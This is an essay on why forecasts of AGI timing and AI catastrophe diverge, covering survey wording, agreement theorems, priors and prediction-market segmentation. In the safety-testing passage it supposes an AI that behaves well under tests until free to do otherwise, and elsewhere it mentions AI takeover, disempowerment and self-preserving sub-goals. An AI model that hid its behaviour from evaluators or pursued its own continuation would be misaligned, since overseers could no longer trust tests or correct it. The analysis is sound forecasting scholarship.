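Two forecasts can also give the same date while answering different questions. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which uses a Turing test, noticed that a large gap with Metaculus had closed and that both sites now gave 2030, but pointed out that they were using different definitions.

### One population, two dates

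The largest effect of wording on AGI dates appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which put different questions to random subsets of the 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023. One group forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

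The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The two dates were also more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the question about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate. They may also have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction. That mistake is easy to make, since even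 a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment".

Even with one definition, the answer depended on the format of the question. Half the respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. The other half gave the years by which the probability would reach certain levels, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years. That 17-year difference is larger than the 14-year difference between the XPT's superforecasters and experts. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

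### A share of votes is not a probability

In its first wave, in 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at that point as the best match for what had happened. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute originally reported the first figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

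A forecaster can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win the election. In the same way, a panellist's forecast of the vote depends both on what they think will happen and on how they think the panel will judge it. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability p. They expect a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scored the answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the expected share:

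p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If the panel will be unanimous and correct, an answer of 23% means a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress when it had happened, and 20% would see it when it hadn't, the same answer means a chance of only about 4%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability. The answers therefore can't be converted into probabilities.

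After two readers raised the problem, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question's design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could objectively score a direct forecast, whereas votes can be counted. They also said that this was one of 18 questions and that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. One critic suggested asking for both the probability and the vote, which would keep a question that can be scored while also showing what people believe.

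The scenarios also caused confusion. The slow one included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought AI had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching that scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030, while some other people thought AI had already reached them.

### What would count as a catastrophe

Suppose AI systems gain control of governments and most of the world's resources. The economy booms, nobody dies, and people live comfortably but never regain any say over their future. Samotsvety's members were forecasting a takeover by misaligned AI, so their 25% estimate covers this outcome. The extinction questions in Grace and colleagues' survey also cover it, because they included "permanent and severe disempowerment". The XPT and LEAP would not count it as a catastrophe.

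| What AI does | Kills over 10% within five years (XPT, LEAP) | Leaves fewer than 5,000 people (XPT) | Causes extinction or permanent collapse (adversarial collaboration) | Takes power or disempowers humanity (Samotsvety, Grace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes power without killing anyone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kills a billion people while taking power, and the economy then grows | Yes | No | No | Yes |
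| Kills two billion people in an accident, after which humanity recovers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takes power and quickly kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration defined existential catastrophe narrowly. It counted only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. One commenter on the study estimated that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI would qualify, since a takeover would probably make the economy grow and leave some people alive. The researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which also covers a permanent dystopia, but had struggled to write satisfactory criteria for it. Their advisers who were concerned about AI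 risk thought extinction and collapse covered enough of the risk.

The same participants also estimated the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned side's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, compared with 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The two sides were therefore closer on this question when measured by ratio (32 instead of about 170), but further apart in percentage points (31 instead of 20).

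Wording can also change risk estimates illogically. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In another random group, the median was 10% for the same outcome happening *because humans can't control AI*, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

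### How much wording can explain

Differences in wording and format between surveys or platforms can shift AGI dates by decades, so a gap of a few years is weak evidence that people disagree. For example, Metaculus's date is 2033 and LEAP's is 2050, but the two forecasts use different milestones and different judges, and LEAP's assumes that AGI arrives this century. Comparing risk estimates across studies requires similar caution, especially when only one counts takeovers that leave people alive.

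Superforecasters and experts in the XPT answered identical questions and still gave probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 that differed eightfold, so differences in wording can't explain the gaps between them.

The groups might still have read the same words differently. For instance, concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration might have overlooked the strict definition and given their estimate for every kind of AI takeover. The commenter estimated that only a quarter of those takeovers would meet the definition. If that is right, and all of the concerned participants but none of the sceptics made this mistake, the concerned median would fall from 20% to 5%, still about 40 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

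## Why would rational forecasters be expected to agree?

The superforecasters and experts who disagreed about AI in 2022 knew that they disagreed, because they had seen each other's numbers and argued about them in teams. If a capable person thinks a risk is eight times as high as someone else does, they may know something the other person doesn't, so their estimate is itself evidence. A theorem from 1976 implies that people who start from the same assumptions and take this evidence fully into account can't knowingly go on disagreeing. When people do knowingly go on disagreeing, at least one of the theorem's premises must be false.

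### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability under three conditions, even if they don't know each other's evidence. First, they have a common prior, which means they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Second, they are Bayesian, so when they learn something they discard the possibilities it rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest to get a new probability, called a posterior. Third, their posteriors for the event are common knowledge, which means each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

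To prove this, let P be the set of situations consistent with everything the two people commonly know. Ann's information divides P into separate pieces. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, q₁, in every piece. The event's share of the prior probability is therefore q₁ within each piece, and so also q₁ across P. The same argument with Ben's pieces shows that the event's share of P equals his posterior, q₂. Both numbers are the event's share of the same set under the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

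Aumann uses an example with four equally likely states to show that people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. The states could be the possible values of a hidden card numbered 1 to 4, with Ann and Ben each estimating the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. If the card is a 1, Ann says one half and Ben says one third.

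Each can work out the other's number in advance. Ann knows the card isn't a 4, so Ben must think one third, and Ben knows that Ann would think one half whatever the card was. But Ben doesn't know that Ann knows his number. For all he knows, the card is a 3, in which case Ann would think it might be a 4 and Ben might therefore be certain.

### Agreeing by exchanging numbers

Ann and Ben can settle this by telling each other their estimates. Ben says "one third", so everyone learns that the card isn't a 4. Ann already knew that, so she says "one half". If the card had been a 3, she would have known it after Ben's announcement and said "zero". Because she didn't, Ben rules out the 3 and moves to one half as well. They now agree, though neither has told the other what they saw.

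In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two Bayesians with a common prior who take turns stating their probabilities and updating on each other's will agree after a finite number of steps, provided each could have learned only finitely many things. They also built examples in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. The probability the two people settle on can differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly, although such cases are rare.

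A probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, which can slow agreement. In another of Aumann's examples, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it in private. Someone who tosses it once and sees heads gives a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss, but so does someone who sees three heads in four tosses. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the other person made may give more weight to their own tosses. Further rounds of announcements still lead the two to agree.

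Reaching agreement doesn't have to take long. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: after two Bayesians exchange about 1,000 bits, roughly 125 typed characters, there is less than a 10% chance that their probability estimates still differ by more than ten percentage points.

When two people fail to agree after talking, it is hard to prove that they have different priors. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, showed that any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two rational people with a common prior, unless one of them claims to be certain and the other doesn't immediately agree. But explaining a long stalemate this way requires a contrived arrangement of who knows what. Forecasters also exchange reasons, which should help them agree sooner.

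The common knowledge premise is more demanding than it looks. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof also assumes people commonly know which prior they share and that they all update on it correctly. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior and commonly know each other's numbers, but still disagree because one of these further assumptions fails. Strangers on a forecasting platform could easily be in this position. But according to Cowen and Hanson, small doubts about the other person's honesty, or about whether they have understood each other, allow only small differences of opinion. A gap of 20 percentage points would require serious doubts.

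### Why a willing opponent is bad news

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) applied the same idea to betting in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They proved that if traders have already made every deal worth making, new private information gives them no reason to trade again, because anyone who accepts a trade reveals something about what they know.

In their example, a bet depends on which of two outcomes, X or Y, occurs. There are five possible reports, and everyone agrees on the probability of each combination:

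| Report | X happens | Y happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann learns whether the report's number is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Ben learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if X happens, and Ben wins a dollar from Ann if Y happens. The report is number 3. Given what Ann knows, X has a two-thirds chance, and given what Ben knows, Y has a two-thirds chance, so the bet seems good to both of them.

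Each should ask when the other would accept. Ben would refuse after report 1, which favours X. So if Ann knew the report was 1 or 2 and Ben accepted, it would have to be 2, which favours Y, and Ann should refuse. In the same way, Ann would refuse after report 5. If Ben knew the report was 4 or 5 and Ann accepted, it would have to be 4, which favours X, so Ben should refuse. Both would therefore accept only after report 3, when the two outcomes are equally likely. The bet seemed to offer each of them a two-thirds chance of winning, but the chance is only one half, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn it down.

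The no-trade theorem allows traders to have different priors, but it requires what Milgrom and Stokey call concordant beliefs, which roughly means that traders agree on how to interpret new information. Traders with different priors would bet against each other at the start, and after that, news would change the price without giving them a reason to trade. Heavy trading after every AI announcement therefore suggests that traders interpret the news differently, that new traders keep arriving, or that people are betting for other reasons, such as enjoyment. If one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%, both should want to bet with each other at 5%, unless a practical barrier stops them.

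### Do rational people have to share a prior?

Economists and philosophers have argued most about the common prior. Aumann took the idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that preferences are personal but not that probabilities are. In a passage that Lederman quotes, Morris also argues against common priors on the grounds that, by Aumann's theorem, they would make public disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Aumann had already acknowledged that such disagreement might be evidence against common priors, but he did not think it was conclusive, because people who respect each other can still suspect each other of bias.

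Hanson (2006) defends common priors by arguing that Bayesians who agree closely enough about how they came to have their priors must have the same priors. Cowen and Hanson illustrate the intuition with a person who realises that a memory error has suddenly changed a belief they had held for years. The person would want to correct the error, so it is hard to see why they should keep a prior they got by chance.

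This argument applies well to AI forecasters. In Samotsvety, for example, the members from outside effective altruism gave a lower estimate of AI risk than the group as a whole. Suppose a member admits that they would have started with a different view if they had made different friends at university. They then need some reason to think that their own friends led them closer to the truth. If they have a good reason, it is information they can share.

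Cowen and Hanson suspect that most disagreements are dishonest, meaning that people break rules of reasoning they expect others to follow. People tend to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others, and they criticise others for assuming the same. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

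Cowen and Hanson also describe a pattern that honest disagreement should follow. If two people are rational and share a prior, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. In the debate about AI risk, anyone who follows it can predict this easily, so at least one premise must be false. The false premise need not be honesty, because superforecasters can point to their scores and AI specialists to their knowledge as some evidence for trusting themselves. Much of Cowen and Hanson's case also rests on informal observations of how people argue.

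### What shared evidence does to different priors

People with different priors still have to respond to evidence in predictable ways. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that "anything can happen" once economists give up the common prior. The effect is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Bayes' rule says that

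new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't).

In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the median sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. Their odds were about 0.0012 and 0.25, which differ by a factor of 208. Suppose they both see evidence that they both judge to be ten times likelier if the danger is real. Each multiplies their odds by ten, so the sceptic moves to 1.2% and the concerned participant to 71%. The table shows what happens as the shared evidence becomes stronger:

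| How much likelier the evidence is if the danger is real | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 times | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 times | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 times | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 times | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

Both people respond correctly to the same facts, yet the gap between their probabilities more than triples before it starts to shrink. Their odds differ by a factor of 208 in every row, so only overwhelming evidence brings their probabilities close together.

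Reassuring evidence can also make forecasters seem closer to agreement than they are. If the sceptic and the concerned participant both see evidence that is ten times likelier when there is no danger, the sceptic's forecast falls to 0.012% and the concerned participant's to 2.4%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 2, but neither has persuaded the other of anything, and their odds still differ by a factor of 208. The ratio of odds is therefore a better measure of whether the two sides are converging.

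The outcome is very different if the two people share a prior but have seen different evidence. Suppose both started at 1%. The sceptic then saw evidence that divided the odds by about 8.4, and the concerned participant saw independent evidence that multiplied them by about 25, which gives the same 0.12% and 20%. If they pool what they know, the combined evidence multiplies the original odds by about 2.9, and both end up at 2.9%. Their odds, which had differed by a factor of 208, are now equal. If each knows the other's prior and knows that their evidence is independent, they can do this calculation from each other's estimates alone.

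### When people interpret the evidence differently

All of these calculations assume that both people agree on how strong the evidence is. According to the classic theory, people who see the same endless stream of informative evidence eventually agree, even if their priors were very different. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a tiny amount of uncertainty about what the evidence means can be enough to prevent this.

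Their simplest model has two possible states of the world, A and B, and an endless series of signals that are either "a" or "b". Suppose Ann is almost sure that 70% of the signals will be "a" if the state is A, and Ben is almost sure that the figure is 72%. Each allows a very small chance that the signals are meaningless. If exactly 70% of the signals turn out to be "a", Ann becomes nearly certain that the state is A. Ben expected 72%, and luck can't explain the difference in an endless series, so he decides that the signals are meaningless and returns to his prior. If their priors for A were one third and two thirds, their final beliefs will be at least a third apart whatever they observe. Yet before seeing any signals, each was almost sure that they would learn the truth and that the other would not.

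Whether disagreement is permanent depends on the form the uncertainty takes. Agreement still holds if, for example, the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. Even beliefs that end up far apart may first stay close for a long time. But the result undermines the assumption that people with enough shared experience will end up with a common prior. Nielsen and Stewart likewise find that Bayesians can move further apart as their shared evidence grows.

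More evidence can change what earlier evidence seems to mean. Acemoglu and his co-authors imagine inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Finding radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but finding it everywhere in the country would suggest that the detectors were faulty.

Safety tests on AI systems could easily cause this kind of disagreement. Suppose a system behaves well in thousands of tests. A sceptic may think this result is ten times more likely if the system is harmless than if it is dangerous, and lower their estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 0.012%. A concerned forecaster who thinks a dangerous system would behave well until it was free to do otherwise learns almost nothing from the tests and stays at 20%. Their odds now differ by a factor of about 2,080, and more tests of the same kind would not bring them closer together.

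### What each explanation predicts

| Why they disagree | After the two sides share what they know | After both see the same new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each side has information the other lacks | The ratio of their odds falls towards 1 | Both multiply their odds by the same factor |
| Each side doubts the other's honesty or competence | Estimates alone have little effect, but reasons they can check reduce the ratio | Both multiply their odds by the same factor |
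| They have different priors | The ratio stays large | Both multiply their odds by the same factor |
| They interpret evidence differently | The ratio stays large or grows | Their odds change by different factors, perhaps in opposite directions |

Forecasting communities may disagree because they don't share information with each other, as the comparison with separate financial markets suggests. In that case, contact between them should close much of the gap. But if they have different priors or interpret evidence differently, most of the gap should remain even after long conversations. Experiments that bring the two sides together can therefore help distinguish these explanations.

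Experiments that bring disagreeing forecasters together to talk can mislead in both directions. Some knowledge takes weeks of reading to pass on, so a short meeting may not produce agreement even if the forecasters disagree only because they have different information. People may also compromise out of politeness, in which case their estimates should drift back once they stop talking. If the disagreement persists, researchers can ask each side in advance how likely a particular event would be if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. People who differ only in their priors should give the same answers.

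## In what sense are forecasting communities separate markets?

Economists call markets segmented when people cannot or do not trade in each other's venues, so the same claim can have different prices. Forecasting communities partly resemble such markets, since superforecasters, AI specialists and Kalshi's traders are mostly different people with different rewards and sources of information. Financial economists have two classic accounts of how segmentation affects prices, and both start with the people missing from the market.

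### Investors who don't know about a stock

Merton's *A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information* (1987) starts from the fact that investors own only a small fraction of the thousands of securities on sale. In the model, people hold a security only if they know about it, and learning about it has a fixed cost. Merton compares this to needing a receiver to pick up a broadcast. A company can announce its earnings, but the news won't reach people who have never followed the company. Existing shareholders have already paid the fixed cost, so they get more out of the same announcement.

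When some investors don't know about a company, its share price is lower, even if everyone who does know about it agrees about it. Each informed investor puts a fraction Δ/(δσ²) of their wealth into the company, where Δ is the extra return it offers for its own particular risk, σ² measures that risk, and δ is how much the investor dislikes risk. If only a quarter of investors know about the company, each of them has to hold four times as much of it as they would if everyone knew. Other things being equal, they will do that only if Δ is four times as large, so the shares have to be cheaper.

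Understanding AI risk also takes up-front work. Samotsvety's members spent several weeks on one long report about power-seeking AI. Someone who has done that reading may learn a lot from a new safety test that means little to someone who hasn't. Publishing evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that every community will absorb it. Merton describes a similar problem in finance, where academics still disagreed about whether small companies' shares had unusually high returns six years after the first study reported the effect.

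### Pessimists who can't bet

In 1977, the economist Edward Miller pointed to a different group of missing investors, those who think a share is too expensive but can't sell it short. Short selling means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Without that option, these investors can only stay out, and the price reflects the opinions of the optimists who remain.

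*Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2004) turns this argument into a small model. Suppose the average investor values a share at $100, and individual valuations are spread evenly up to κ dollars either side of that. If investors' dislike of risk would normally lower the price by $4, the price in dollars without short selling is 100 + κ − 2√(4κ) when κ is at least 4.

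| Range of valuations | Price with short selling | Price without it | Investors who hold the share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96 to $104 | $96 | $96 | All |
| $84 to $116 | $96 | $100 | Half |
| $64 to $136 | $96 | $112 | A third |

The price rises as people disagree more, even though the average opinion stays the same. In *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, Bart and Masse (1981) summarise Miller's view that a price reflects only "the most optimistic minority who are trading the issue". Real share prices fit the theory. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports significant overpricing in stocks that combine wide disagreement with limits on short selling, and no systematic overpricing when either condition is missing.

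In a prediction market on human extinction, sceptics can bet by buying "no", but people who think extinction is likely can't usefully bet because they could never collect. The market price would therefore lean towards the sceptics. Among people who study AI risk for a living, the bias could run the other way, because someone who finds the idea absurd is unlikely to stay in the field.

### Where the comparison breaks down

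| Financial markets | Forecasting communities | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Investors hold only what they know about | Forecasters follow only some questions and arguments | Merton's informed investors agree with each other, but AI specialists don't |
| Richer traders have more influence | The same is true on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket | Metaculus and most surveys use medians, in which money has no influence |
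| Traders can't easily move money between some venues | Metaculus scores, mana and academic citations count mainly where people earned them | Some people belong to several communities |
| Some traders have local information | AI companies' staff see unreleased systems, and superforecasters know how often similar predictions failed | People can share information without trading |

Forecasting communities differ from markets most seriously in that nobody can buy or sell a survey median. The XPT's estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, can therefore stay apart for years without costing anyone money.

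### What happens when two venues merge

Even if people could trade on every forecast, a single price would not mean that they agreed. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied traders who use the Kelly rule, which tells bettors how much to stake to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run. A trader with wealth w who gives an event probability p will buy

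w(p − m) ÷ [m(1 − m)]

contracts at price m. A negative number means betting against the event. Every purchase needs a seller, so the traders' orders have to add up to zero, and this happens only when m equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose every trader on venue A thinks an event has a 1% chance, every trader on venue B thinks it has a 20% chance, and each venue's traders have $1,000 in total. While the venues are separate, the prices are 1 cent and 20 cents. Once they merge, the price is 10.5 cents. B's traders spend about $106 on "yes" and A's traders spend about $905 on "no", which buys each side about 1,011 contracts. The prices have converged without any trader changing their beliefs.

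The new price depends on how much money each group of traders has. If A's traders had four times as much as B's, it would be 4.8 cents. Something close to this happened on Polymarket in 2024, when a trader known as Théo held more than 20% of the shares that would pay out if Donald Trump won the presidency, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*. The largest holder on Kamala Harris's side had 7%.

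When a group is split almost evenly between two answers, a few extra people can change the median sharply. If 101 people say 1% and 100 say 20%, the median is 1%. If two more people say 20%, the median becomes 20%. Merging two survey panels can therefore produce a median that depends almost entirely on how many people the organisers recruited from each side.

Traders' confidence also affects the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who bets only a fraction of the Kelly amount behaves like someone whose belief lies between their own estimate and the market price. If B's traders bet half the Kelly amount and A's traders bet the full amount, the price falls to 7.3 cents, and B's traders act as if they believed the probability was 13.7%. Respecting other people's opinions is reasonable, but a group that does so more than its opponents loses influence over the price.

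A merged market can still become more accurate, because traders who predict well become richer and so have more influence on prices. If the event in the first example doesn't happen, A's traders end up with $1,106 and B's with $894, so the price of the next similar event is 9.5 cents. If it does happen, B's traders end up with $1,905, and the next price is 19.1 cents. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that wealth shifts between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would shift belief between their forecasts. But this requires a series of events that resolve, and bets on human extinction can't provide a long one.

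The merged price may also differ from what the two sides would conclude by sharing their evidence. In the earlier example, two people saw different evidence and reached 0.12% and 20%. Pooling that evidence would have brought both to 2.9%, but if they had equal wealth and traded by the Kelly rule, the price would be 10.1%. This price assumes that traders don't try to infer what others know from the price. Traders who did could get closer to 2.9%.

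### Separate prices for the same event

Real-money venues disagree with each other. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) collected 102,275 non-sports events from ten prediction markets. For each event, they used an AI model to find the 20 most similar events on other venues, had a language model compare the resolution criteria, and checked samples by hand. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related counterpart on another venue.

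Seven of the venues allowed a proper price comparison. Even in the most heavily traded matches, prices were typically off by 2–4% after trading costs. Roughly speaking, a pair of contracts certain to pay $1 often cost 96 to 98 cents. Many of these gaps lasted most of the time both markets were open, and the same venue usually had the higher price.

In the largest test, the 2024 US presidential election, Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices differed by about 3 cents on average before election night, and sometimes by as much as 7. The contracts were slightly different, since Polymarket's depended on news networks calling the race and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated. Small differences in wording can matter more in other markets. Kalshi settles its market on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket's version used LaGuardia Airport, and the matching method wrongly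 treated the two markets as the same.

Gebele and Matthes attribute the gaps to practical barriers, such as having to tie up money on both venues until the event resolves, rather than to different beliefs. However, their data cover prices, not what traders believed. Barriers explain why a gap persists but not what creates it, because in the two-venue model, two groups with the same beliefs would set the same price even if they could never trade with each other. When one venue's price is consistently higher, its traders may be more confident that the event will happen.

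Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, found an even larger average gap of 6.2 percentage points across nine betting platforms in the same election. Six of these were bookmakers, whose odds include a profit margin that the calculation did not remove, so the true gap was probably smaller. They also estimated that nearly 85% of new information affected prices first on Polymarket or the British exchange Betfair. This suggests that prices on the other platforms followed those two, so the markets were only partly separate.

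Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, found weaker links. They studied more than 2,500 political markets on Kalshi, Polymarket, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. Prices for identical contracts diverged, daily price changes were only weakly related across exchanges, and arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks, when information was most plentiful. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, prices tended to reverse the previous day's movement, which suggests that traders were overreacting. Both studies could be right if prices on different exchanges followed the same broad trend over weeks but moved almost independently from day to day.

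Most of the public argument was about accuracy. Clinton and Huang reported that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. A later version of *Prediction Markets?* specifies that PredictIt's figure is for the eve of the election, while the other two are averages across all active political markets. Kalshi's head of media relations told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets" because accuracy should mean calibration, meaning that events priced at 70% should happen 70% of the time.

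Kalshi has a point about the percentages. If a venue listed only events with a true probability of 70% and priced them all correctly, 30% of its favourites would still lose. The venues also listed different events, some harder to predict than others. But Clinton replied that the paper's main finding was inconsistent pricing, which good calibration doesn't rule out, because two venues can both be well calibrated overall and still price the same event differently.

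The researchers suggested that Polymarket, which doesn't cap positions, attracts a different class of trader. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that the median political trade was around 45 contracts on both Kalshi and Polymarket. If the two crowds differ in how much they bet, the difference is probably among their largest traders.

A gap of 3 cents is minor when a contract costs 50 cents, but it would be large for AI risk, because the XPT's eightfold gap on extinction was less than 3 percentage points wide. Prices on Kalshi's presidential market moved in steps of one cent, so a similar market couldn't have displayed the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38%. If a market like this linked two communities, most of their disagreement about extinction could persist.

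### How people sort themselves into communities

Barriers can keep opinions apart only if the communities started with different opinions. They may have done so partly because people choose which community to join. The XPT's organisers looked for experts at organisations that work on existential risk, as well as at universities and AI companies, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

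The experts' ties to effective altruism (42% had attended one of its meetups) could have raised their median estimate, but only up to a point. Even if every expert who had attended gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, the overall median would be at about the 86th percentile of the estimates from the 58% who hadn't. That could be well above that group's own median, but some of its members must still have given an estimate that high. The 42% covers all the tournament's experts, and the share among AI specialists may have been different.

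About half the experts also dropped out. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk or had more free time. Without the dropouts' final forecasts, nobody can tell which way their departure moved the median.

The communities seem to misjudge each other. The XPT participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-run risks. Traders who could see only the prices in their own market would make the same sort of mistake.

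Experts also differ in what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, two-thirds of them academics. Their views fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that might escape control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

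The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. (The paper's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which conflicts with the 37% who knew at least a little about it.) Safety researchers knew slightly less about some standard machine-learning concepts. Both sides therefore had local information, as in Merton's model.

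Field concludes that better explanations of basic concepts could help, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who already doubt AI is dangerous have less reason to read about it. The sample is also weak, since only about one in ten invitees replied, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Experts could disagree with everyone else because of who chooses to enter the field, even if the experts had learned nothing. In a population of 1,000, for example, 100 people might think a technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while the other 900 think the chance is 0.5%. If 20 of the worried people and 10 of the others decide to study the danger, the median estimate in the new field will be 10%, although the median in the whole population is 0.5%.

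If worriers tend to become risk experts, the same gap should appear in other fields. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives XPT participants' median forecasts of the chance that a pandemic kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters put it at 4% for engineered pathogens and 3.62% for non-engineered ones, while experts put it at 10.25% and 8.14%. The gap is almost as large in relative terms for non-engineered pathogens, although there is far more historical evidence about them. This fits the idea that worriers become experts, but only about a dozen specialists in biological risk took part, and they may well know more about ordinary diseases too.

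The choice of group matters for policy. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk from biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do, and leans towards the superforecasters.

### Which arguments get written down

Arguments go through a similar selection. In the January 2023 post *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere observes that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against. A fellow member of Samotsvety compares this to Christian apologetics, where believers work full-time on answering objections and few unbelievers care enough to spend their careers replying. As a result, even a fair-minded reader may think the believers are winning.

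The same member suggests that someone whose first reaction is that AI risk can't be more than one in a million will probably move on to something else. If such critics had to spend years on their case, it might become much stronger. Their absence works like a ban on short selling, because the debate reflects the views of the people who stayed.

The effect can be large. Suppose a reader starts at 1% and hears five independent arguments that each double the odds. The reader ends up at 24%. If there are five equally good arguments on the other side that nobody has developed, the answer should still be 1%. A careful reader can allow for the missing arguments, but has to guess how good they would have been.

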